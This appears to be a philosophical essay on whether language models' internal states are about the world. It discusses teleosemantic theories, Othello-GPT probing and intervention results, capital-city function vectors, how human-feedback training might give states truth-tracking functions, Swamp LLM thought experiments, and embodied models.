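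History can supply the missing standard. On the leading account of biological function, a part's function is the past effect that explains why the part is still around. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but animals with hearts survived because of the pumping. Similarly, frogs have speck-detecting cells because the cells helped earlier frogs eat. The specks that fed those frogs were flies, not pellets, so the state has the function of responding to flies and misrepresents the pellet. In Shea's version, as Williams explains it, the frog's task is to catch flies, or nutritious objects, because being a fly or being nutritious explains why the snapping persisted, while being small and black does not.

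"Flies, or nutritious objects" leaves some room for disagreement about what the state represents. Millikan looks at what the rest of the animal needs from the state, which favours food. Neander looks at what the cells can respond to, and argues that the state represents roughly a small, dark, moving thing. Language models present a similar choice, since a state that helps to produce "Warsaw" might be about the capital of Poland or about how people use the word.

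Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that an animal's predator detector may work best if it raises many false alarms, since one missed predator can be fatal. Most of its alarms might then be false, but they would still be about predators, because the detector exists thanks to the few that were right.

The theories also differ over which kinds of history count. Dretske described a learning period in which a state that merely indicates something acquires the function of indicating it. Shea accepts natural selection, learning from feedback, and contributions to the survival of a single organism. This wider view matters for language models because they learn but do not evolve. It also implies that if a trained network were duplicated by accident, the duplicate's states would at first have no content, because it would have no history of its own.

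On Yetman's account, a state represents something if it carries information that the system can exploit, this makes some behaviour robust, and the state helps cause that behaviour. The state's history plays no part in the account. Yetman also objects to tying representation to success, because a driver who holds a map upside down will reliably get lost but is still holding a map. That seems right about the map, but Yetman stays neutral on whether language models represent the wider world or only features of text. A theory needs something more to settle that question, and the main candidate is selected function.

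Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, doubts that theories of function can explain how a system comes to represent anything. Wu distinguishes information, statistical encoding, which compresses regularities in data, and representation proper. In representation proper, the system's use of a state is sensitive to what the state is about, and an error counts as a failure within the system's own organisation. According to Wu, theories of function explain which content a state has but take for granted that the system represents things. Dretske's learning period, for example, requires a system already organised to use the indicator. A defender can reply that selection may have produced that organisation without meaning playing any part in the process. Whether that answers Wu depends on what it takes for an error to count as a failure within the system's own organisation.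 On Shea's theory, the frog can be mistaken about the pellet even if nothing in the frog registers the mistake.

### Maps in the brain

Some internal states seem to represent the world as maps do, through their relations to one another. For example, a rat's place cells tend to excite each other if the places they respond to are close together, so strong connections between cells correspond to short distances between places. Philosophers call such a mapping a structural correspondence. The internal relation can differ from the external one. Cells for neighbouring places can be far apart in the brain, as long as the pattern of connections matches the pattern of distances.

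Correspondences of this kind are even easier to find than information. If we can freely choose the relations and the pairings, almost anything corresponds to almost anything else. For example, we can always pair five coins of different weights with five Polish cities at different latitudes so that heavier coins go with more northerly cities, but this does not make the coins represent Poland.

Large networks offer many opportunities for such matches. In "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" (2024), Huh and colleagues observed that as models get bigger, they arrange the same inputs in more similar ways, and suggested that the models are converging on the structure of reality. Landau and Keren object that similarity between two models doesn't show what either one represents. They also cite a 2026 study in which Gröger and colleagues proved that larger models offer more opportunities for accidental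 matches. Correcting for this removed many of the reported similarities, although some local ones remained.

A correspondence creates content only if the system exploits it, which Williams breaks down into two requirements. First, later processing must be causally sensitive to the internal relation. Suppose that nerve cells differ slightly in hue, and that the order of their hues happens to match some order in the animal's surroundings. The brain does not exploit this match, because no process in it responds to hue. Second, the system's success must depend on how well the internal structure fits the external one. Distances between activity patterns in a frog's brain might by chance match distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy. Even if the brain responded to the distances between its activity patterns, their match with the asteroids would not help explain why the frog gets fed.

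Place cells appear to meet both requirements. In several models of how rats plan, the network of cells is active while the rat is not moving through the corresponding places, and activity spreading along the strong connections picks out the shortest route to a goal. If the connections matched the layout poorly, the rat would choose worse routes. So, unlike in the coin example, the fit between cells and places helps explain the rat's success.

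### A network that learned only Othello moves

Language models also contain many structural correspondences. In a 2021 study that Williams discusses, the activity that colour words produced in three models partly mirrored the similarities among the colours. To find out whether a model exploits such a structure, researchers have to alter the structure and see how the model's behaviour changes, which is easier in a small artificial world.

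In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on transcripts of the board game Othello. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a grid of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. The transcripts listed only the squares played, so the model was given neither the rules nor the fact that there was a board. Its vocabulary was 60 tokens, one for each square that is empty at the start.

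After the model was trained on 20 million randomly generated games, its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training. To check that it had not memorised games, the researchers chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any game that began with it. That copy's error rate on ordinary games was 0.02 per cent.

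One explanation is that the network keeps track of the board. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates this with a story in which you play Othello at home and hear calls from outside that nearly always name a legal next move. You go out and find a grid with two kinds of seeds that shows the exact state of your game. You would naturally conclude that the caller uses the seeds to keep track, though a sceptic would want to move a seed and check whether the call changes.

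Li and colleagues trained classifiers called probes to read the colour of each disc from the network's activity. A linear probe, which only takes weighted sums of the activity, was wrong about more than 20 per cent of squares. A slightly more complex probe was wrong about only 1.7 per cent. The same kind of probe had an error of about 26 per cent on an untrained network, so the information came mostly from what the model had learned rather than from the probe's own computation.

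Next they altered the network's activity in the middle of a game until the probe's output showed that one disc had changed colour, then compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The model averaged 0.12 errors per position, counting both illegal moves it predicted and legal ones it missed, compared with 2.68 for its original predictions. The method also worked for boards that no sequence of legal moves can produce, with 0.06 errors compared with 2.59, so the model cannot have been recalling what usually follows those boards.

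*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) explains why the linear probes had failed. The network classifies discs by whether they belong to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, rather than by colour, so the coding of a black disc reverses with every move. When Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes to read "mine", "yours" and "empty", accuracy rose from about 75 to 99.6 per cent. They could also flip a disc in the network's representation of the board by adding a single vector to the activity at each layer, which left 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the intervention.

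Later researchers obtained similar results with other networks. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Mistral, and concluded that all of them learn the layout of the board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes the emerging view that the network first updates its model of the board and then uses that model to predict moves.

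That picture is a little too simple. Nanda and colleagues had already noticed that, from about the middle of a game, the network sometimes finds the legal moves at an earlier layer than the first one where the complete board can be read. Near the end, when few squares are empty and most of them are legal, it may use a shortcut. It still uses the board, though, because flipping discs late in the game changed its predictions as expected. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024) reports that the network appears to compute the board with many separate rules, each covering a small area. The researchers could not rule out that it also uses a single compact algorithm, but they found no need to assume one. A commenter on their report suggested that such a collection of rules may be close to the best this type of network can do.

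The finding counts against the idea that Othello-GPT has a unified grasp of the game's rules. It is weaker evidence against the claim that the network represents the board, because the rules of thumb explain how the network builds that representation, and using them doesn't make the result any less a representation. Yetman warns that success alone proves little, since a driver who follows the rule "take every right turn" might reach a school without a map. But changing the recorded position of one disc in Othello-GPT changes the predicted moves as the rules of the game require, which is hard to explain if the network doesn't represent the board at all.

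Coelho Mollo and Millière take Othello-GPT as evidence that pre-training alone can give states a function that involves more than text. They distinguish a model's proximate function, predicting the next token, from ultimate functions that serve it. Because there are far more ways to write about a situation than there are situations, a network can save a great deal of capacity by tracking the situation behind the text, and training will tend to favour states that do so. In Othello-GPT, training preserved the states because they matched the board, so matching the board became their function.

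But the board in Othello-GPT is an unusual case, because the moves and the rules completely determine the position. Most of the training games were never played, and had no physical board. A critic can therefore describe the network's state as being about a complicated property of the transcript. Othello gives us no way to choose between that description and one about the board, because the transcript and the board can never disagree, whereas a text about Poland can be wrong about Poland. Coelho Mollo and Millière call games a special case, with fixed pieces and explicit rules, and expect pre-training to produce such functions only in limited domains.

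### The vector that turns Poland into Warsaw

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, gave pre-trained models prompts that asked for the capital of Poland after one solved example, such as the capital of France. They read off the model's provisional answer after each layer. In GPT2-Medium, a small model from 2019, the leading candidate after layer 18 was "Poland". The next layer added a vector, and the leading candidate became "Warsaw".

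To find out what the vector does, they copied it into a prompt that repeated a string of unrelated words ending in a country, such as "table mug free China", with no other hint of geography. The model would normally continue the pattern, but with the vector added, its top prediction became "Beijing". The same vector that turns Poland into Warsaw also turns China into Beijing, as though the network had one operation for going from a country to its capital. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) reports a similar effect in ordinary sentences, where a country-to-capital vector led the model GPT-J to recommend Castries when continuing a sentence about visiting Saint Lucia.

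The operation is unreliable. Across the countries and territories that Merullo and colleagues tested, the vector moved the right capital from roughly tenth to third place among the candidates, but into first place only 21.3 per cent of the time. It had no real effect in about 37 per cent of these cases, and in about 20 per cent of cases for the capitals of US states. Occasionally the model produced the wrong city, such as Vienna for Armenia. The effect on capitals was weaker in GPT-J, a larger model.

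Merullo and colleagues suspect that the model had formed only weak associations for countries that its training text seldom mentions. If so, the failures limit how widely the mechanism applies but don't undermine the claim that it exists. The experiment shows that adding one vector changes the answer, which doesn't quite establish that the network exploits a structural correspondence. For a correspondence between vectors and geography to matter, the network would have to respond to the relation between, say, its France and Paris vectors and apply that relation to Poland. Williams finds this plausible but calls the extension speculative.

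### The world or only the words

Even if that is true, the relation that the network exploits could still be one between words. People write about Warsaw and Poland much as they write about Beijing and China, so the statistics of the words mirror the geography. A network that captured only those statistics would match the geography as a side effect, just as a copy of a map matches the terrain because the original did. In 2021 the philosopher Patrick Butlin, among others, asked whether language models can represent anything beyond such shallow linguistic content. Williams considers the capture of word statistics alone the main rival explanation for every correspondence found so far between a text-only model and the world.

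Separating the two explanations requires cases where word statistics don't match the facts. People mention Australia with Sydney more often than with Canberra, and Nigeria with Lagos more often than with Abuja, although Canberra and Abuja are the capitals. Williams proposes adjusting a network's internal geometry in two ways, once to fit the real capitals more closely and once to fit the word statistics more closely, and measuring which change helps the network succeed more. The network would be exploiting whichever fit helps more.

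The proposal depends on what counts as success. A pre-trained model succeeds when it predicts what people write, whether or not it is true. The model might still represent real capitals as a means to this. To continue a text by someone with poor geography, it could start from the correct capital and then adjust its answer towards a likely mistake. Or it could go straight from the style of the text to the likely words, with no step that represents capitals. Both methods would predict text well, so we can't tell which one the model uses just from knowing what it was trained to do.

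The closest existing experiment is a 2023 study by Chen and colleagues, which Williams describes. They trained probes to read a city's latitude and longitude from the activity of two pre-trained models, then shifted the activity towards or away from the correct coordinates. Shifting it away made the models considerably worse at naming a city's country, while shifting it closer helped only slightly, perhaps because the models were already near their limit. So the models rely on something that matches geography. But Chen and colleagues scored the answers against the facts rather than against what people would probably write, and they didn't try the competing adjustment towards word statistics.

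The evidence that pre-training alone produces states about the world is therefore uneven. Networks carry a lot of information about the world, and interventions show that they use some of it. The evidence is weaker that training kept these states because they fit the facts, since pre-training also rewards states that fit common falsehoods. Coelho Mollo and Millière can answer that a state may have been kept because tracking the facts usually helps with prediction, as the frog's state was kept because specks were usually flies. That answer works only if the network tracks the facts at all, and nobody has yet run the experiment that would show this outside toy domains such as Othello.

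### Conscious experience and living bodies

Some philosophers think that even a clear result from such an experiment would be irrelevant, because no combination of information, use and selection creates genuine aboutness. According to the phenomenal intentionality theory, aboutness comes from conscious experience. When you see a red apple, the experience presents something as being a certain way, and you can know what it presents without a theory of evolution. Other states, such as your belief about Warsaw while you sleep, are about things only through their connection to actual or possible experiences.

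One of the better arguments for this view uses the frog. A theory of function leaves some doubt about whether the frog's state is about flies, food or small moving specks. People who think about rabbits seem to know that they are not thinking about furry shapes or sources of protein, even though these occur together. If function can't explain that precision, perhaps experience can. On this view, anyone who doubts that a chatbot is conscious must also doubt that its states are about anything, however its developers trained it.

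Enactive theories start from living bodies instead. An organism has to keep itself alive, so food, danger and warmth matter to it, and dealing with them is its basic connection to the world. Evan Thompson therefore treats mind as continuous with life. Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin go further and argue that basic minds have no content. On their view, a frog is directed at flies, but nothing in it is true or false, because creatures have states with content only once they take part in social practices with language.

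Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, draws on elements of both views to assess Coelho Mollo and Millière. In one of the article's examples, a cat tracks a mouse's speed and position, and the mouse matters to the cat, all without words. A child likewise has met many cats before learning the word "cat", and the word then attaches to a connection that already exists. Text preserves only what people can share in public. Someone who writes about fire leaves out the felt encounter with it, so training on the text gives a model only the public use of "fire". In Cojocariu's view, learning can't run in the opposite order, from words to experience.

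Cojocariu doesn't deny that training selects states, but argues that theories of function are credible because of animal cases and lose that credibility when applied to language models. A frog deals with flies directly and goes hungry if it gets them wrong. What it represents, what selects it and what it needs all belong to the same world. A language model learns from text, is rewarded for suitable text, and has nothing at stake. Cojocariu writes that even when human raters reward accuracy, the model's connection to the world is borrowed from the raters.

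A model's state also differs from the frog's in how it is caused. The frog's cells stop firing when the fly is taken away. Fires are among the distant causes of a model's state for "fire", but no fire controls it now. Cojocariu imagines settlers who take an Earth-trained model to Mars. The settlers soon use "outside" differently, because going outside there is deadly, but the model keeps suggesting a step outside for fresh air until someone trains it on text from Mars. Cojocariu compares the model to a map of Earth that is accurate in structure but "connected to nothing underfoot".

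### The functionalist reply

Functionalists hold that whether a state is about the world depends on what it does and what it is for, whatever the system is made of. They can accept most of the Mars story. A map of Earth carried to Mars is useless for finding a crater there, but it is still a map of Earth, and calling it accurate implies that it is about something. The model's recommendation of fresh air no longer suits its surroundings, just as an astronaut's old habits might not. This failure shows that the model isn't connected to Mars, but Coelho Mollo and Millière never claimed that it was.

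Aboutness in general can't require present contact either. People think about Napoleon, who is long dead, and most people who think about enriched uranium have never been near any. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that such thoughts reach their objects through chains of testimony, and that a language model is one more link in such a chain. They also deny that a camera or a body would solve the problem by itself. Connecting the word "football" to a stored image of a football only connects one internal state to another, and something must still make the image about footballs.

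A trained response can be about something the animal doesn't need. A sniffer dog has no use for explosives, and its handler decides what counts as a find and gives the rewards, yet the dog's response is about explosives and can be mistaken. A model could acquire a rater's standard in the same way. Cojocariu has a good reply, which is that the dog smells the explosives itself, whereas the model encounters only words.

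The disagreement then comes down to whether testimony alone can make a state about the world. People who learn about uranium from books can build on what they have already perceived and done. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that some representations are basic and that others draw their meaning from these, as words do from thoughts. They place a language model's states about uranium in the second group. A person usually has both kinds of representation, but a language model trained only on text would have to rely on basic representations in other people's heads. Functionalists see no reason why this should matter, provided that the right history connects the model's states to those representations. Cojocariu thinks it is the whole problem, because testimony can extend a creature's contact with the world but can't replace it.

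Functionalists can also reply to theories based on experience by pointing to vision science, which explains many illusions by saying that cells represented an edge where there was none. This explanation works even if nobody experiences the activity of those cells. If only conscious states were really about anything, scientists would need another word for what the cells do, and it would cover the same successes and failures. A defender of the experience theory can accept this and insist that the cells have a lesser kind of aboutness. A chatbot's state could then have the lesser kind without the other, and the two sides would agree about the chatbot but disagree about which kind should be called "aboutness".

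Cojocariu goes further and argues that no test in language could distinguish a model in contact with the world from one that has mastered the traces the world leaves in text. That may be true of conversation, but it is less clearly true of interventions on a network's internal states. When the facts and the wording disagree, interventions can at least distinguish a state that follows the facts from one that follows the wording.

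## The argument that human feedback gives models truth-tracking tasks

Pre-training rewards a network for predicting text, so it is hard to show that any of its states has the function of matching the facts rather than the wording. Training on feedback may make this easier to show, as it did for the octopus that was rewarded with crabs for being right about the pools. Coelho Mollo and Millière make this argument for chatbots in a paper they first posted in 2023 and published in its final form in February 2026. Williams starts from the same kind of training to work out what task a chatbot performs, and therefore what would make one of its answers a failure.

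### The vector grounding problem

Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether a language model's vectors, and the text they help to produce, can be about things outside language even if nobody interprets them. They call this the vector grounding problem, and they distinguish five different relations that researchers call "grounding".

- Referential grounding connects a representation to the thing it stands for, as the word "Paris" connects to the city.
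- Sensorimotor grounding connects a word to stored sights, sounds or movements, such as "football" to the feel of kicking one.
- Relational grounding connects a word to other words, such as "bachelor" to "unmarried".
- Communicative grounding is what two speakers do when they check that they mean the same thing, for instance by asking the other to rephrase.
- Epistemic grounding connects words to a store of facts, like the medical rules in MYCIN, an early program for diagnosing blood infections.

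They argue that only referential grounding solves the problem, because the other four kinds of grounding connect representations only to other representations. MYCIN's rules about bacteria, for example, are strings of symbols, and something still has to make those symbols refer to bacteria. Logical words are a small exception. The meaning of "and" may consist entirely of the inferences it allows, so a model that learned those inferences from text might capture its whole meaning.

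Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, accepts this approach but thinks it separates reference too sharply from relations among words. A text-only model can learn only from those relations, so if one of its states comes to be about Paris, it does so through them. Rhee also doubts that reference is a direct link between one word and one thing. We judge whether people are referring to Paris in France by how they use the name, including whether they can tell it from Paris in Texas and accept corrections. Rhee concludes that language models may have a derivative kind of reference, inherited from human practice. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept much of this, since their theory doesn't require a separate state for each word.

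The theory requires both information and the right history of selection. Coelho Mollo and Millière think the information requirement is the easy one to meet. Williams is less sure, because people often talk about things that are absent, past or fictional, so the word "coconut" is a poor sign that there is a coconut nearby. But a large body of text can still carry information about coconuts in general, such as where they grow. It is harder to explain why training on text would keep a state because it fits the world.

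### If Kraków became the capital of Poland

Williams approaches this question by asking what task a model performs. On the theory Williams applies, a structure inside a system represents what it mirrors only if the match helps the system succeed, so we need to know what counts as success before we can tell whether the match helps. A chatbot's behaviour fits at least two descriptions of its task. When it completes "The capital of Poland is", it may be naming the capital or producing the word people would most probably write next, and "Warsaw" succeeds at both as long as Warsaw is the capital.

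To separate them, Williams imagines that Poland officially moves its capital to Kraków. The news spreads slowly, so for a while most people keep writing "Warsaw". Nobody retrains the model, and it keeps answering "Warsaw" too.

| Situation | Answer | As a prediction of what people write | As an answer to the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the move | Warsaw | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| After the move | Warsaw | Succeeds | Fails |
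| After the move | Kraków | Fails | Succeeds |

Suppose Poland has just moved its capital from Warsaw, and the network has not changed. "Warsaw" is still a good prediction because the statistics of what people write have hardly changed. But it is now a false answer to the question, and a model whose task is to name capitals has made the same mistake as a person who hasn't heard about the move.

The example shows that the two tasks differ, but not which of them a given model has. Williams settles that by looking at training, in an argument with three premises:

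1. What counts as success for a system depends on which results of its behaviour led evolution or learning to stabilise that behaviour.
2. In pre-training, only the match between the model's output and the next token stabilises its behaviour. The truth of the output has no effect of its own.
3. In RLHF, raters prefer some answers to others partly because they are true, and their preferences stabilise the model's behaviour.

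So a model trained by RLHF can have tasks that require it to tell the truth, whereas a pure text predictor's only task is to continue text.

Premise 1 is the historical theory of function, which philosophers such as Yetman do without. Facts affect pre-training only through the text, though even this may seem to contradict premise 2. People write "Warsaw" because Warsaw is the capital of Poland, but nothing in the procedure would detect a falsehood that people commonly write. By contrast, a rater who marks down a false answer is responding to that answer's falsehood.

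A critic can apply the same reasoning to premise 3. The reward depends on the rater's verdict, and a rater who hadn't heard about Kraków would keep rewarding "Warsaw". *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper presented at a 2026 machine-learning conference, argues on similar grounds that fine-tuning directs a model's states towards what people believe. Williams's contrast therefore holds only to the extent that raters' verdicts depend on whether the answers are true. That is enough to conclude that feedback *can* create truth-tracking tasks, but not how often it does.

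How to interpret the experiment Williams proposes, which would adjust a network's geometry to fit either the real capitals or the word statistics, also depends on the model's task. Suppose an adjustment makes the model say "Canberra" where people would usually have written "Sydney". A pure text predictor would then be worse at its task, but a model that RLHF has given the task of answering correctly would be better at its own. Williams points out that which correspondence a network exploits, and so what its states represent, could therefore depend on which task is used as the standard. In principle, the same structure could represent different things in two models.

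### Judges who rank answers only for accuracy

Coelho Mollo and Millière apply the same idea to a model's individual states. Their argument from post-training goes like this:

1. A state represents something if it carries information about that thing and a process of selection or learning kept the state for carrying it.
2. A language model's states carry information about the world, by way of the people who wrote its training text.
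3. When developers train a model to prefer accurate answers, the states that help to produce those answers persist because of the information they carry.
4. So some states of a model trained in this way represent the world.

They add that if such states help to produce a piece of text, the text is about the world too, whoever reads it.

A simplified case illustrates premise 3. Judges compare pairs of answers from a model that has already learned to follow instructions, and rank them only by how much truth and how little falsehood they contain. Developers then train the model on the rankings with DPO.

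Some invented numbers show how this could work. Suppose that the judges prefer "Canberra" to "Sydney" as the capital of Australia. The model begins by giving "Canberra" a probability of 0.3 and "Sydney" 0.6, because people mention Sydney more often. DPO adjusts the model so that the following formula gives a high probability to the choice the judges made:

P(Canberra preferred) = σ(β log(π(Canberra) / π₀(Canberra)) − β log(π(Sydney) / π₀(Sydney))).

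As before, π₀ is the earlier model and π the new one. They start out the same, so both logarithms are zero and the formula gives 50 per cent. Suppose training then moves the probabilities of "Canberra" and "Sydney" to 0.8 and 0.1. "Canberra" is now 2.67 times as likely as it was and "Sydney" one sixth as likely, a relative shift of 16 to 1. With β set at 0.5, the formula gives 80 per cent.

If the judges had ranked cities by how often people mention them alongside Australia, they would have preferred "Sydney", and the same algorithm would have pushed the model toward that answer. The algorithm works the same way under either standard, so the standard of accuracy has to come from the judges.

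One pair of answers might only teach the model to put one word after another, but training on thousands of pairs favours changes that help across many of them. A state that registers which city people mention most with a country gives the right answer for France but the wrong one for Australia and Nigeria. Training on all three therefore favours a state that registers which city is the capital, since it gives the right answer each time. If the data included only countries like France, both kinds of state would do equally well, and we would have no reason to say that training had selected for facts about capitals. So premise 3 depends on the data as well as on the judges' good intentions. Coelho Mollo and Millière restrict their claim to subjects where the training emphasised accuracy, but the data for such a subject would also need to include cases where the familiar answer is false.

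Real raters also weigh whether an answer is helpful and harmless. Coelho Mollo and Millière think these standards involve the world too, because advice about catching a train helps only if the train runs. Cojocariu replies that whatever standard the rater applies, the model receives only a number attached to a piece of text. But a reward can select states because they track the world, even if the reward itself doesn't describe the world. The pleasure a rat gets from food doesn't describe the maze, yet it can help reinforce states that represent the maze. For the argument to work, the number must depend on the facts in a regular way.

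### How little the conclusion claims

Coelho Mollo and Millière compare a chatbot's states to the brain cells that represent edges, and nobody thinks those cells understand or know anything about edges. The argument also doesn't show that a model has beliefs or a conception of truth, because a state can have the function of fitting the facts even in a system that has no concept of a fact.

Wojciech Kryszak, commenting under Coelho Mollo and Millière's post, worries that the standard is too easy to meet. Engineers tune the controller that holds a machine at a set speed or temperature, and they keep the settings that work. Kryszak asks how a fine-tuned language model differs, given that people judge the success of both. On the theory, it may not differ much. A speed controller's inner signal could represent speed, and could misrepresent it when a sensor sticks. Coelho Mollo and Millière can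 accept this, since they already credit single brain cells with content. But then their conclusion, if true, gives chatbots a property that some very simple devices share, so it doesn't show that chatbots think.

The content might also be strange. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that training could lead a model to track features of the world that don't line up with human concepts. A country's capital and its seat of government can differ, for example, as Amsterdam and The Hague do in the Netherlands. If no training question depended on that difference, the history of rewards would not determine whether a state that produced "Warsaw" was about the capital or the seat of government. This is the same problem as in the frog case, and more varied questions would reduce it without necessarily removing it.

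### Whether a late stage of training can matter so much

In 2024 the philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objected that fine-tuning is too minor for the role this argument gives it. Base models were already impressive before anyone fine-tuned them, and their performance made people ask whether they mean anything. Grindrod finds it odd that "a relatively marginal procedure" should determine whether a model has intentionality. The objection applies only to fine-tuning as a source of meaning, since Grindrod thinks a chatbot's words can get their meaning from the public language.

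In the published version of the paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that how well a system performs is a separate matter from whether its states are about the world. Many simple animals have such states but do nothing impressive, and a complex system might do impressive things without them. They used fine-tuning to explain why some of a model's outputs count as errors about the world, never to explain why models are so capable. A small change can make that kind of difference, just as a signature adds almost nothing to a contract's text but makes it possible to breach the contract.

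The reply seems right, and the word "marginal" is also out of date. Coelho Mollo and Millière observe in their 2026 post that fine-tuning has become increasingly central to what models can do. But neither point resolves a different worry about the late stage. Selection is supposed to explain why a state is there. If pre-training created the state that produces "Warsaw" and post-training didn't change it, feedback doesn't explain why it is there.

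In biology, selection can maintain an old trait as well as create a new one. Fish that have lived in dark caves for many generations tend to lose their eyes, which suggests that in lit water selection keeps removing fish that see badly. Feedback could maintain a network's states in the same way, provided that it would have changed them if they had produced false answers. But states can also survive for reasons unrelated to accuracy. The drift penalty in RLHF discourages all changes from the earlier model, whether that model's answers were true or false, and a state that plays no part in answering the training questions may stay as it was.

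Which states feedback changes depends on the training algorithm. At the start of training, DPO weights every preference pair equally, so it strengthens a true answer even if the model already preferred it. Methods that compare a model's attempts at the same question provide no training signal when every attempt succeeds. Since almost any base model can name the capital of Poland, such methods might leave the state that produces "Warsaw" unchanged while reshaping the states behind facts the model gets right only half the time. The argument from post-training would then be strongest for facts that are difficult for the model. For the easiest facts, it would have to rely on the claim that feedback would have corrected a mistake if the model had made one.

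### Swamp LLM and lucky pre-training

If history gives states their content, two identical networks can differ in what their states are about. Donald Davidson's Swampman thought experiment, which Landau and Keren describe, raises the same problem. Lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a human being. Swampman behaves as the original person would, but neither evolution nor learning has shaped his states, so on a strictly historical theory none of them is about anything.

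Coelho Mollo and Millière construct a version for language models that they call Swamp LLM. Developers train one model with pre-training and feedback. They also initialize a second network with random weights, which by coincidence exactly match those of the trained model. The second network would give the same answers to the same prompts, yet Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that its states represent nothing. When the network is created, nothing in the world has influenced its states, and they have no functions because no process selected them. So there is no objective basis for calling some of its outputs correct and others incorrect.

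This doesn't affect the copies of a model that companies run on many machines. A copy has its weights because of how training shaped the original, much as a chick has a heart because of what hearts did for its ancestors. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that even brief fine-tuning would begin to give Swamp LLM's states functions, and Shea takes the same view of Swampman once he starts learning from his successes and failures.

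Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest that a model can acquire a temporary function from a prompt alone, without fine-tuning. For example, a prompt might list colour words with numbers that specify each colour, and leave the last number for the model to fill in. Whether the model succeeds then depends on what the colour is like. Some research suggests that networks handle such prompts by running something like a learning procedure internally, with no change to their weights. If that counts as learning, Swamp LLM could go from having no content to having some within a single prompt. Many people will take this as a reason to doubt that such a procedure is selection at all, since nobody tells the model whether its answer was right.

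In a variant called lucky pre-training, the second model goes through pre-training but not feedback, and again ends up by coincidence with exactly the weights of the fully trained model. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that its states would keep any content they got from predicting text, but would lack the content that feedback gave to states in the first model. In Williams's Poland example, after the move to Kraków, both models would answer "Warsaw" because they have the same weights. The model trained with feedback would have failed at its task, while the lucky one would have predicted the text correctly.

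Chance will never produce such a pair, but current practice produces something fairly close. Some developers train a new model to match the outputs of older models that were trained with human feedback. The new model may answer questions just as accurately, but it was rewarded for matching the older models, even when their answers were false. One could reply that the developers chose the older models partly for their accuracy, so the selection for truth took place one step earlier. Coelho Mollo and Millière's theory allows long chains of this kind for testimony, and it isn't obvious why they should be less acceptable here. But anyone who accepts them here has less reason to insist that feedback on the model itself makes the crucial difference.

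### Whether history can explain what a model does now

The duplicates also raise a doubt about whether content of this kind helps explain behaviour. We usually mention what a state represents to explain why something happened, as when we say that a rat turned left because it represented the food as being on the left. Swamp LLM and its trained twin behave the same way for the same physical reasons. If their states differ in content, the content seems to play no part in producing either one's behaviour.

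Dretske answered this kind of worry by distinguishing what triggers a piece of behaviour from what set things up so that the trigger would have that effect. The prompt and the present weights explain why a chatbot prints "Canberra" now. Its history explains why it has weights that lead from that prompt to that word, and part of the explanation is that Canberra is the capital and judges rewarded answers that said so. Swamp LLM's weights have no such explanation, because they arose by coincidence.

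History can explain that, but it is a fact about the past. An engineer who wants to know what Swamp LLM will print tomorrow can ignore how it came about. Coelho Mollo and Millière say in their post that a good theory of content for neural networks should help to predict what happens when researchers intervene on a state. An intervention would have the same effect on the duplicate as on the trained model, so requiring a selection history doesn't help with that prediction. The prediction depends only on the information the state carries and how the rest of the network uses it.

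History provides a standard of error. The engineer can predict that both networks will print "Warsaw" after the capital has moved, but needs a standard to say that one of them is wrong. People who want only to predict and control a model may therefore be content with an account like Yetman's, which leaves history out. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* goes further and argues that a system can deal competently with the world even if its states aren't directed at the world.

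The standard could also come from the intentions of the people who design and use a system. Swamp LLM could then get things wrong as soon as someone used it to answer questions, which many people will find more sensible than the historical verdict. But its success would depend on what people want from it, as a map's does, and Coelho Mollo and Millière set out to show that a model's states could have meaning without depending on people in this way. Selection history is attractive because it supplies a standard without anyone's interpretation, but nobody could find that standard by examining only the network.

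### Cameras and robot bodies

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a model doesn't need a camera or a body to make contact with the world, because a text-only chatbot can have the right history if its trainers reward accuracy. They also argue that neither is enough, though many people expect otherwise, and give examples of systems that see or move but gain no contact with the world by doing so.

CLIP is a model with one network for images and another for text. It is trained on batches of photographs and captions to give matching pairs similar vectors and mismatched pairs different ones. This connects words to pictures, so CLIP has some sensorimotor grounding. But the training objective only measures how well CLIP matches captions to pictures in a batch, and Coelho Mollo and Millière see no clear pressure to track anything beyond what the matching requires. They therefore doubt that CLIP's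 states are about the dogs and bridges in the photographs.

This verdict is harder to defend than it looks. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that Othello-GPT came to represent a board because tracking the board was an efficient way to predict moves. Tracking dogs may likewise be an efficient way to match captions to photographs of dogs, and a photograph, unlike a game transcript, is a direct effect of the dog it shows. They could answer that Othello's strict rules force a network to track the board, while captions are loose enough that many shortcuts will work. Researchers would then have to determine by experiment what CLIP learned.

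SayCan gives a language model a body by combining it with a robot that can carry out simple actions. If someone says they have spilled a drink and need help, the language model breaks the request into steps, such as finding a sponge and bringing it over, and separate control systems move the robot. The designers did not train the language model on the results. If the robot drops the sponge, nothing in the language model changes, so the robot's successes and failures can't give the model's states any new function or change what they are about.

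Having a body can still matter. Newer systems such as RT-2 and OpenVLA start with a model trained on text or images, then train it further to turn camera input and spoken or written instructions into movements. Coelho Mollo and Millière think this can give states a new function tied to physical success. Their 2026 post adds Google's Gemini Robotics and the π-series from the company Physical Intelligence, whose training also uses the position and movement of the robot's own body. In these systems, perception, action and success are part of the same training process, as they are for the frog. Coelho Mollo and Millière leave open whether, in systems that combine several models with tools and memory, the content belongs to one component or to the whole.

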